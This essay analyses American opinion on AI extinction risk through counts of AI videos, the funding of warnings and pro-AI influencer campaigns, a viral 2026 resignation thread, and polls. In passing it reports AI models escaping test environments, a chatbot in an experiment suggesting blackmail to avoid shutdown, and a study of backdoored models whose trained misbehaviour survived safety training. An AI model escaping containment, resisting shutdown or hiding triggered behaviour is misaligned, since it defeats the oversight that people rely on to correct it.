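Headlines like those in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments mainly address the second reason. They do little to persuade someone who accepts that AI is dangerous but thinks climate change is more urgent. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43.3% against 27.8%). The statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war may have prompted this objection, and many people replied that AI wasn't as bad as either. A warning without the comparison might meet less resistance.

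Some of the other objections are now outdated. One person pointed out that Siri couldn't take dictation reliably, and another thought AI only rewrote existing information. An account of an AI system breaking out of a test is a more direct answer to "not yet" and "humans will control it" than a prediction is. This may be why the Hugging Face story impressed the focus groups.

But Rethink Priorities warned that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions. Someone who finds the whole idea of extinction from AI absurd might give the first objection that comes to mind, such as that pandemics matter more. If a campaigner answers that objection, the person may think of another.

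## What AI videos and their comments say, and who sees them

In an experiment, everyone in the treatment group sees the warning about extinction, but on YouTube and TikTok it competes for viewers with videos of dancing pandas and job-search tips. Most popular AI videos there don't mention extinction.

### The topics of 25,000 videos

The largest recent count is *Memes > Doom*, from the political scientist Andy Hall's newsletter, Free Systems. It covers about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026 that matched keywords related to positive or negative views of AI. Together, the videos had more than 2 billion views.

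Software transcribed the videos, and language models classified them in three passes. The first pass labeled each video's relevance and its stance toward AI. The second rechecked those labels strictly, because the researchers preferred missing a video to mislabeling one. The third assigned each video a topic from a fixed list. The researchers checked samples by hand to set the confidence threshold for the models' labels.

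Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that resisted it by about 3 to 1. Free Systems weighted the topics within each group by views, so one video with a million views counts as much as a thousand videos with a thousand views each.

| Embracing AI | Share | Resisting AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and effects made with AI | 43% | Creative theft | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
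| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
| Education | 8% | General dislike of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centers | 6% |

The resisting topics add up to only 81%, so about a fifth of that group's views went to topics the post doesn't list.

Existential risk is a much smaller share of all the videos. The post leaves unclear whether the 3 to 1 ratio applies to views as well as to the number of videos. If it does, existential risk received 8% of a quarter of the views, which is 2%, or roughly 40 million.

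The category is also broad, including a clip about Anthropic's new model falling into the wrong hands, which is a worry about misuse, and one that calls AI "demonic." Many of the most popular videos showed famous figures such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, or summarized their opinions. Actual arguments about extinction probably got well under 40 million views.

### What the 3 to 1 ratio measures

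One reader objected that the analysis classified the creators' opinions and not the audience's. A video with 2 million views and a comment section full of complaints about "AI slop" counts the same as one that viewers loved. The post partly anticipates this objection. It says the ratio doesn't mean that people feel positive about AI, which is why it calls the two groups "adopters" and "resisters". But it also describes social media as a leading indicator of public opinion, without testing whether viewers come to agree with what they watch.

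Another reader questioned whether memes made with AI belong in the positive group. The post's case for including them is that silly AI videos are a major part of how Americans experience the technology. That is probably true, but a video of a dancing panda expresses no opinion about AI, and someone could make one while expecting AI to end humanity. The choice matters a lot to the headline result. Without the memes, the ratio falls from 3 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. Without the videos showing off creative tools as well, it falls to about 1.3 to 1. (Both figures again assume that the ratio applies to views.)

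Content made with AI can reach a huge audience without containing any information about AI. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of more than two dozen channels that used synthetic hosts and automated narration to imitate news reports, some about events that never happened. Those channels had nearly as many views as all 25,000 videos in the Free Systems sample combined.

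The 40 million figure for existential risk may also look low to anyone who follows the subject, since four videos alone total about 29 million views. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours says its video *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* has passed 10 million views and its next one 3 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports 10 million for a video by the YouTuber Drew Spartz and 5.8 million for the trailer of *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from advanced AI.

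This doesn't contradict Free Systems, because its sample excludes anything posted before 2026, and at least the two 80,000 Hours videos are from 2025. It does show how much a topic's total views can depend on a few popular videos. If the keyword search missed a single existential risk video with 10 million views, the topic's share of resisting views should have been nearly 10% instead of 8%.

### What a fair count would need

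A fairer count would use a sample that doesn't depend on keywords associated with liking or disliking AI. A longer list of enthusiastic keywords would turn up more enthusiastic videos, whatever the true balance, and neutral explainers may not match either list. The best alternative would be to ask a representative group of people to share their viewing histories. These would include videos that discuss AI without using the expected words, and would show how many different people saw a warning. View counts can't show this because one person may account for 50 views.

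The count should also reflect how long people watch. A person who watches ten minutes of a documentary about superintelligence adds one view, and so does a person who watches a ten-second panda clip. Video length differs greatly between YouTube and TikTok. In a set of videos about health uses of AI, described below, transcripts averaged about 5,450 words on YouTube and 276 on TikTok. Existential risk would probably have a larger share of viewing time than of views, since interviews and documentaries tend to be long.

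Outsiders can only estimate viewing time. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch assumed the average viewer watches a third of a video. A creator whose work he rated replied that viewers watched about 40% of one of the creator's good 12-minute videos but only 12% of his most viewed podcasts. The creator also said some podcasts buy views through advertising, and suggested checking for unusually few likes. For example, a podcast with 20,000 views and 50 likes has probably paid for much of its audience.

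Labeling errors matter more for small categories such as existential risk, which drew about 8% of resisting views. If the language models had wrongly assigned just 3% of the other resisting views to existential risk, those errors would account for nearly 3 of the 8 percentage points. Free Systems says it calibrated the models against hand-checked samples but doesn't give an error rate for each topic.

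### Other studies of AI videos

Upbeat AI videos were common well before chatbots. In *Rage against the machine?*, Schwarz and Unselt (2024) studied YouTube videos about AI from 2018, looking at threat (how dangerous a video makes AI seem) and efficacy (whether it suggests that society can do something about the danger). They found four patterns: high threat, high efficacy, no threat, and a balance of threat and efficacy. The last two were the most common. Schwarz and Unselt concluded that these mostly positive or neutral videos didn't adequately explain the risks or how society should respond to them.

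Existential risk was more prominent in a 2025 study of more popular videos. In *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI*, Omeonga wa Kayembe (2025) analyzed the titles and descriptions of 157 English-language YouTube videos. By the study's lists, 23 videos (15%) concerned "ethical and existential risks" and only 6 (4%) concerned job losses, the reverse of the order Free Systems found.

Much of the difference comes from the two samples. Omeonga wa Kayembe required videos to be at least five minutes long and chose those with the most views, likes, comments and subscribers. This would leave out most short clips of people complaining that AI took their job. The category also included both extinction and ordinary ethical dilemmas. Because the study used only titles and descriptions, it may have counted mild discussions with frightening titles.

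Omeonga wa Kayembe also looked for words associated with more views, likes and comments, and concluded that controversial subjects and creative uses of AI did well while speculation about the future did not. This evidence is weak because, with 2,001 keywords and only 157 videos, many keywords would appear to do well by chance. The successful ones included generic words such as "sets," "me" and "least."

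The most careful comparison of platforms, *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is about health rather than extinction. It covers news articles, research press releases, YouTube videos, TikTok videos and Reddit posts about health uses of language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The final sample had 21,773 items from December 2022 to December 2024, although a technical fault ended the TikTok data in August 2024.

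YouTube and TikTok had the most positive tone of the five, and news was roughly neutral. About 31% of YouTube videos mentioned how language models generate text, compared with 0.2% of TikTok videos. YouTube and the news were about equally likely to mention risks to individuals, such as relying too heavily on AI for decisions (62% for both). TikTok and Reddit were less likely to mention risks of any kind. A language model labeled the content, and its risk labels matched human labels only moderately well, so small differences between platforms may not be real.

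Like Free Systems, these studies found that videos about AI are more often cheerful than alarmed. They also suggest that someone who learns about AI from long YouTube videos will hear much more about its dangers than someone who learns about it from TikTok. Free Systems combined the two platforms, which hides this difference.

### Commenters and silent viewers

Researchers know less about the comments. Omeonga wa Kayembe recorded how many comments each video had but not what they said, and Free Systems classified only the videos. Zhou and colleagues describe a study by Wang and colleagues of reactions to AI-generated art on TikTok. Some people found the pictures unsettling, and others objected on principle to AI copying human artists. That objection fits the Free Systems results, in which creative theft was prominent. But none of this shows how comments under extinction warnings divide between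 fear, agreement and mockery. Tina Law's study of YouTube videos, described earlier, may help, since she plans to analyze the comments too.

Even a perfect count of comments wouldn't show what viewers think, because so few of them comment. In Donati and Song's Facebook test, only about 1% of users did. Suppose 80,000 viewers find the engineer's warning reasonable and 20,000 find it absurd. If 0.5% of the first group and 3% of the second comment, the video gets 400 supportive comments and 600 hostile ones, even though four in five viewers found the warning reasonable.

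The bias can also go the other way. On a channel devoted to AI risk, loyal subscribers may write most of the comments while skeptics leave after 20 seconds, and the owner may delete hostile comments. Finding out what viewers think would require surveying them, including those who stopped watching.

Public data provide little information about who those viewers are. Some creators reach people who would probably not look for a warning about superintelligence. Janet Oganah, who makes TikTok videos about AI and work, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that about 70% of her audience are women, with viewers in the US, the UK, East Africa and the African diaspora. 80,000 Hours thinks its video viewers are less likely than its readers to have found its work some other way, but also probably less engaged. It values an hour of viewing between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading its website,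 so even with its own viewing data, it is very unsure how much its videos accomplish.

### Who pays for warnings about AI

Some of the best-known AI risk videos depend on nonprofits and donors. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to the Inquirer. A paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. The creators already had large audiences, so these figures reflect the value of an established channel more than public interest in extinction.

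The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks. At least 60% of what they made in that time had to be about AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

A sponsored creator doesn't necessarily share the sponsor's beliefs. Hank Green, who hosts SciShow, told the newspaper that he leans toward thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us." He said he wanted to expose viewers to a variety of views.

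Abramovitch collected cost figures for some of these channels. 80,000 Hours spent about $126,000 on its first video, including staff time. At 10 million views, that is a little over a cent per view, excluding any spending on promotion. The animation channel Rational Animations told him it had spent about $4.4 million in all. Spartz estimated that his channel had cost $200,000 in total, including a year of his own time.

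Abramovitch's rankings of the channels are much less reliable than these costs. He multiplied viewing minutes by his own ratings of the audience, of how well the message came across, and of how far he agreed with it. The creator who disputed his estimates of viewing time also said that Abramovitch had overstated the cost of the creator's short videos by a factor of three and underestimated their viewing minutes by a factor of ten. With the creator's corrections, the channel's score rose from 18 adjusted minutes per dollar to 389.

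Some channels do not rely on large donors. Doom Debates' *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*, a funding appeal for an online debate show, says viewers have donated more than $250,000. YouTube advertising brings in only about $5,000 a year.

Some critics think this funding explains why people distrust AI. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called the distrust manufactured. He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argues that a small circle of donors has put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk. Even if that total is right, much of the money went to research and policy work that few people outside the field see.

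The content of the videos is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's explanation. Existential risk, the topic these donors care most about, accounted for only 8% of views of videos that resist AI. The largest topic was creative theft, and the opposition there seems to come from artists who fear for their work. Donors may have made the idea of extinction more familiar, but their influence can't explain most of the hostility to AI on these platforms.

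### Who pays for praise of AI

AI companies and their supporters also pay creators, both to advertise products and to influence policy. Most of the very large fees are for advertising products. CNBC, as quoted in Aftermath's *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers*, reported that Microsoft and Google had paid creators $400,000 to $600,000 each for partnerships lasting several months, citing one unnamed person familiar with the deals. Some creators also get travel, event invitations and early access to new tools, according to Entrepreneur's *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000*.

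A paid video on how a chatbot can organize your week would probably fall under careers and productivity in the Free Systems analysis and count as embracing AI. The analysis doesn't separate paid posts from unpaid ones, so it can't show how much of the 3 to 1 ratio comes from posts that companies paid for.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. That total includes money from both OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers election spending in general, so it reveals little about how much reached influencers.

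One of the largest groups is Leading the Future, a political fundraising committee that favors lighter regulation. By February 2026 it had raised more than $125 million, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Its donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. OpenAI says he gave in a personal capacity and that it doesn't direct the group.

Leading the Future has a sister nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found records of only $500,000 going from Leading the Future to Build American AI by the end of 2025. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that Build American AI had about $50 million in cash by August 2026. At its planned $100,000 a month for creators, the Future of Life Institute would take more than 40 years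 to spend that much. But Build American AI also pays for ordinary advertising, including a campaign in favor of data centers, so the two budgets aren't directly comparable.

IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes a Build American AI campaign that reportedly paid influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's progress. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the campaign came to light after an agency offered money to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers political influencers. Lorenz and a colleague later connected Build American AI to two X accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer," that seemed to be on opposite sides. If that connection is right, some of the most extreme posts about AI doom came from people trying to discredit the idea.

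Model Republic's November 2026 investigation *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found a larger campaign on X, identifying more than 80 influencers who had probably received money to share articles about AI. Their links passed through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. There were at least two dozen AI campaigns, many of which promoted chip sales to China or attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke." Only three of the articles urged caution about AI.

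Most of the posts didn't say that anyone had paid for them. One post that disclosed payment mentioned Build American AI. The tracking links are good evidence that the posts belonged to organized campaigns, but don't show who paid for most of the posts. Urban Legend declined to comment. The campaigns relied mainly on links to articles, so they may have had little effect on people who get their information from videos.

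Platform rules don't reliably ensure disclosure. TikTok bans paid political posts, including those by creators, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found paid political content there anyway. In one campaign, the disclosures had ended up in a hidden section of the comments. Other campaigns pay many little-known creators small sums to publish hundreds of nearly identical posts, which could produce the illusion of consensus described earlier.

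### Disputes over accuracy

People who make videos warning about AI also face pressure to exaggerate. Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it at first. Then he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder," based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Ranking systems that reward clicks and replies would favor that kind of change, although a single video isn't proof that the new title increased the views.

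The new title had a basis in the research, but a viewer who read only the title could think that an AI had tried to kill a real person. The experiment used an invented scenario, so whether the video misled people depends on how many watched long enough to learn that.

Another advocacy video drew criticism from a writer on AI risk who wants people to take it seriously. The video said an Anthropic study had found that AI deception can be undetectable. In that study, researchers trained models to misbehave in response to a certain trigger, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. The critic pointed out that later work had caught such models with simple tests of their internal activity. The later work doesn't show that anyone could detect deception a model developed by itself. Still, "undetectable" goes further than the original study, which mainly tested whether training could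 remove the behavior.

The same video displayed a "70% chance of extinction" and attributed it to two chatbots. The critic noted that at least one of the prompts had asked for a blunt and entertaining answer, and that a newer chatbot had given a lower figure. Presenting the figure this way is the more serious fault, because a viewer could easily take it for the result of a calculation. A chatbot's estimate that changes with the wording of the question is almost no evidence about extinction. The critic accepted that outreach involves a tradeoff between accuracy and entertainment, and admitted that their own more careful introduction hadn't gone viral.

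Simplifying can also make a warning milder. A post on fromjason.xyz said that Green had left out the most consequential word of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, presumably "extinction." That criticism is fair, since viewers can't judge whether to agree with the statement without knowing what danger it describes. The post also said that this wasn't the document that several Nobel Prize winners had signed. That looks mistaken, because Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis both signed the statement in 2023 and won Nobel Prizes the next year.

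*The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) makes a different criticism, that the documentary treats unequal positions as equals. For example, it puts Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Weiss-Blatt describes as an author of Harry Potter fan fiction. That description is selective, since Yudkowsky has also written about AI risk for more than 20 years. Her criticism is reasonable if the film presents near-certain extinction as a mainstream expert view. It is much weaker if the film only presents catastrophe as a serious concern, since 78% of the AI experts in the survey described earlier said technical researchers should be concerned about it.

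## The September 2026 resignation post and the polls around it

Videos about existential risk got roughly 40 million views in the Free Systems sample. On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon posted a resignation thread on X that got more than 115 million views in about two days. A view on X may last only as long as it takes to scroll past, so the two counts aren't strictly comparable. Still, no earlier resignation from an AI company seems to have drawn nearly as much attention. Several pollsters asked Americans about AI in the weeks after the thread.

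### What Coxon posted and who agreed

Coxon, who was 27, joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026. In a thread on X, he announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives," and wrote that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade." According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (2026), he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted anything, so the thread's reach didn't depend on X alone.

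Coxon acknowledged that this was no secret, since the heads of AI companies had said similar things in public. He added that many executives and senior researchers among his colleagues chose careful words for the press but told him privately that they were afraid.

Some of those colleagues publicly agreed that same night. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks, another safety lead, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate."

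Reports sometimes conflated what each person had said. Coxon's "end of the decade" was about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. Axios described all the researchers as warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade," a stronger claim than Hubinger made.

Politicians responded quickly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported that within about 48 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell." Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former Treasury minister in the UK called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wanted mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). By September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,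 had published an essay urging the leading US companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it.

### What he gave up

In Axios' *Scoop*, an interview from the day after the thread, Coxon said he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Employees had to stay six months for shares to vest, and he had been there for four. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, which answers part of the objection that insiders talk up the danger for money.

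Giving up unvested shares doesn't remove all doubt about Coxon's financial motives, because he still owned shares in OpenAI. He could profit if alarming talk makes every AI company look more valuable, or lose money if it leads to strict regulation. His sacrifice is also hard to measure without knowing what the unvested shares were worth. Gizmodo pointed out that he would now have more job options than he did a week earlier.

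Because he had been at Anthropic only a short time, he gave up less money by leaving than a long-serving employee with more unvested shares would have, and he had less time to learn what other teams knew. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he was worried about what the race would push companies to do later.

### Why earlier warnings reached fewer people

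Two earlier resignations make a useful comparison. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Both posted their reasons on X.

| Who resigned | Line that reporters quoted | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
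| Jacob Coxon | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | More than 115 million in about two days |

Coxon's thread got about 19 times as many views as Leike's and over 100 times as many as Sharma's. Lichtenberg at one point writes "over 100 million accounts," but that figure counts views, so the number of people was certainly smaller.

Judging by the quoted lines, Coxon's post seems different from Leike's, though Lichtenberg also calls the two nearly identical. Leike complained about a company's priorities, and Sharma's warning was vague. Coxon told readers that they might be dead in four years and that the people responsible agreed. A sentence like that is easy to repeat and hard to ignore, even for someone who thinks it's ridiculous. Wording is therefore a possible explanation, along with the ones people usually give.

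Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the AI industry. Trackers showed opinion on data centers shifting from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, Gallup and Economist/YouGov polls both put opposition to a local data center at 71% or higher. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity prices.

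People who already resent AI companies may be quicker to share a post accusing them of recklessness. But worrying about an electricity bill is very different from worrying about extinction, and resentment of American data centers can't explain why people in other countries shared the thread. Opinion was also already turning when Sharma resigned, so a gradual change in mood would have to explain a hundredfold difference in seven months.

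**Recent incidents.** In an interview with Wired, Coxon gave timing as the explanation. Over the summer, AI systems, including two OpenAI models, had escaped from the restricted environments where companies were testing them. Days before the thread, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said that AI was entering a frightening phase. These events made the warning feel less like science fiction, as the Hugging Face story did for the focus groups described earlier.

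**Endorsement by colleagues.** Hubinger's reply made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as a newcomer who had misunderstood his workplace. It came within hours, so it could have helped the thread spread for most of its run. But Hubinger may also have replied because the thread was already spreading.

An open letter from July 2026 is a partial test of these three explanations. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They signed after the OpenAI models escaped, when most Americans already opposed data centers, and the letter had far more endorsement than Coxon did. Yet Lichtenberg reports that it produced nothing like the same political response. Those conditions may have helped Coxon, but they evidently weren't enough by themselves. Unlike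 his post, the letter didn't involve a single person giving something up or include a sentence as blunt as his.

**Ranking and early amplification.** X's formula gives extra weight to predicted replies and copied links, so a post that believers want to share and skeptics want to dispute could do well on both. X also lowers the scores of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, which would have worked against Coxon because few of the thread's viewers can have followed him beforehand. The Wall Street Journal's exclusive may have helped offset this by giving journalists and large accounts a reason to share the thread in its first hour.

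In the song-download experiment, the same song could be a hit in one group and a failure in another. Coxon's thread may likewise have owed much of its success to chance, depending on who happened to see it first. An information or availability cascade could then have carried it further. By Lichtenberg's count, the resignation was at least the fifth notable safety-related departure or mass statement since 2023. People looked for what was special about the thread only because it had gone viral, and in hindsight any post picked that way will seem to have had special advantages.

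These explanations can all be partly right. The incidents, the blunt wording and the newspaper exclusive probably gave the thread an unusually strong start, and ranking and copying then increased its reach. Nobody outside X can say how much each contributed.

### What X's records could show

A public view count is a single total. X presumably has much more detailed records, and some of them would separate the explanations.

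| Explanation | Useful records | What they would show if it were right |
|---|---|---|
| Feed ranking | Where each view came from: ranked feeds, reposts, searches or outside links | Most views came from recommendations to people with no connection to Coxon or anyone who reposted him |
| Early amplification | The time of each repost and the size of the account | Views jumped after a few large accounts shared the thread |
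| Press coverage | Views that arrived from news sites | A large early share came from articles |
| Colleagues' endorsement | Minute-by-minute views, and who saw Hubinger's reply | Growth sped up after the reply, and people who had seen it shared the thread more |
| Data-center hostility | Earlier posts by people who shared the thread | Many had posted against data centers, especially in the US |
| Recent incidents | Views of other AI warnings since July | Warnings in general were reaching more people, including those by unknown authors |
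| Chance | Views of very similar posts from the same week | Near-copies had wildly different results |

Some of these patterns would still be ambiguous. If people who saw Hubinger's reply shared the thread more often, the reply may have persuaded them, or they may have read the replies because they were already interested. The effect of ranking is even harder to separate from the audience's reaction, since the software predicts what people will do from what they have done before. If X recommended the thread to millions of strangers, the software may have created their interest or correctly predicted it.

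A better test would have been to withhold the ranking boost from a random 1% of X users that week and compare how often they and other users saw the thread. The difference would measure the effect of ranking on the thread's reach. Platforms often run such experiments on their own products, but X has not released one covering those days.

### How much could one post move a national poll?

The thread probably reached too few Americans to change national opinion directly. If half of the 115 million views came from the US and each person saw it twice on average, about 29 million adults would have seen it, or 11% of US adults. As with the video in the first section, a 5-point effect on those people would move the national figure by about half a point, which is too little for ordinary polls to detect.

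News coverage could have reached many more people. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), a Reuters report on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults, says that 69% had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. That question fits Amodei's essay better than Coxon's thread, and people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news. Any change in the September polls reflects the thread, the essay, the politicians' reactions, the OpenAI incidents and other events together, so the polls can't isolate the thread's effect.

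### What the September polls asked

On September 16, Politico published a poll of more than 2,000 US adults. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who were "almost certain." Another 22% saw very little or no risk. The headline's "terrified" overstates this result, since the question was about likelihood, not worry.

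In the same poll, 26% thought AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. Landymore concludes that the public largely believes the leaders. But the other 74% must include people who weren't sure, and people can think a warning is sincere but wrong.

CBS News published its own poll two days later. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people and wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

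Quinnipiac University released its poll on September 30. Its headline figure of 73% came from the question "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The words "could potentially" make it easier to express concern. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Coxon's warning was mostly about losing control of AI, while most people were more concerned about human misuse.

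The answer options greatly affected how radical the public looked. Politico found that 48% wanted to pause AI development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Many people who support a pause in a poll without a middle option may want something milder.

Comparing polls that asked different questions can produce misleading trends. In October 2025, Yahoo News and YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The Argument's June poll found only 27% who thought extinction likely, while Politico's September figure was two-thirds. The first and last figures alone suggest a rise of more than 10 points, but public opinion surely didn't halve by June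 and then more than double by September. The polls described the danger in different words and used different scales for its likelihood, and "moderate" is an easy choice for respondents who have no idea.

Polls on the pace of AI development provide an example in the other direction. In May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. In an AP-NORC poll released on October 8, the figure was 64%, as Ortutay and Sanders reported. Treating these two separate polls as a trend would suggest that the September warnings had reassured people.

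### Questions asked both before and after

Polls can show whether opinion moved only if they repeat a question. Three of the September polls had published earlier results for comparison, and the YouGov results are available separately for liberals and conservatives.

| Question | Earlier result | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% | +3 |
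| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March 2026 | 53% | −2 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% | +19 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% | −1 |

The Reuters/Ipsos comparison has the best timing, because the two polls were only about a month apart. Reuters described the 39% as the highest since the question was first asked, but that was only in March. If the August poll was about the same size, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly 4 points, so the 3-point rise may not be real. Only 11% said AI was having a positive impact, which leaves half of the respondents unsure or not answering, so opinion could still shift a lot.

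Quinnipiac called its result little changed. Its March poll had 1,397 respondents, and if September's was similar in size, the true change could range from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 2. The average of the Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac changes is a rise of half a point, give or take about 3 points. This average is crude because the questions and starting dates differ, but it suggests that the September events didn't cause a large swing in general attitudes to AI. A rise of 2 or 3 points is still possible.

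Neither of those questions mentions extinction, though, and a warning about extinction could change beliefs about it without changing what people think of AI in daily life. YouGov's question is much closer to the subject. Its figures for liberals show a large rise since 2023, but most or all of that rise could have happened before Coxon posted in September 2026.

### The longer record

Americans' views of AI worsened well before the thread. The Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, around the launch of ChatGPT. It then changed very little, standing at 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

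Part of the early rise could come from a change in wording. Roser (2026) explains in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that Pew's 2021 question began with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs," with recognizing speech or pictures as examples. Those examples sound harmless. But Pew treats the results as one trend, and a 15-point rise is probably too large for the wording to explain fully.

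The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a later increase. The share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share without an opinion fell by 7 points and the share expecting more good fell by 4, so much of the increase could have come from undecided people making up their minds.

Pew may have missed this shift because its question offers a middle answer, which 37% of respondents chose in 2026. Someone who goes from mildly positive to mildly negative can answer "equally concerned and excited" both times. Quinnipiac doesn't offer a middle answer, so the same person would change from the positive answer to the negative one.

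Answers to other repeated questions also shifted before September. Gallup (2026) found in May that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), based on a survey that ended in August, reported that Americans had grown more pessimistic about AI as more of them used it. If opinion was already worsening by about a point a month, as Quinnipiac's figures suggest for the year to March, a third of the Reuters/Ipsos rise from August to September would have happened without any new warning.

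Concern about extinction fell between 2023 and 2024, while Pew's measure of general concern hardly changed. YouGov (2023) found that 46% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about extinction in April 2023 and 43% in November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported a figure of 36% from a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults that used the same wording.

Prominent warnings were frequent in the spring of 2023, including the Center for AI Safety's statement in May. The decline suggests that concern about extinction can fade when such warnings become less frequent. If so, a rise in September 2026 might also shrink over the following year. But three polls aren't enough to establish a pattern, and AI capabilities have changed far more since 2024 than between 2023 and 2024.

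By September 2026, concern had clearly recovered, at least among liberals. YouGov put it at 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives, both above the late-2024 figure for the whole population. In a poll from February and March 2026, 41% of adults were concerned that a technology would end the human race, according to YouGov (2026). That question didn't name AI, and naming a cause tends to raise concern, so the result can't show whether the recovery had already begun.

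British polls show how quickly answers about extinction can change. YouGov (2023) asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and the share choosing AI jumped by 10 points in 2023, after six years of tracking. YouGov linked the jump to that year's warnings. But ChatGPT and similar programs had also come out since an earlier poll in February 2022, so people may have been responding to the technology as much as to what experts said. In September 2026, after the new warnings, YouGov published another British poll, titled *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

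### Why liberals changed and conservatives didn't

In 2023, conservatives were slightly more concerned about extinction than liberals. That has since reversed, and other polls also show more concern on the left, although the size of the gap depends on the question. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity.

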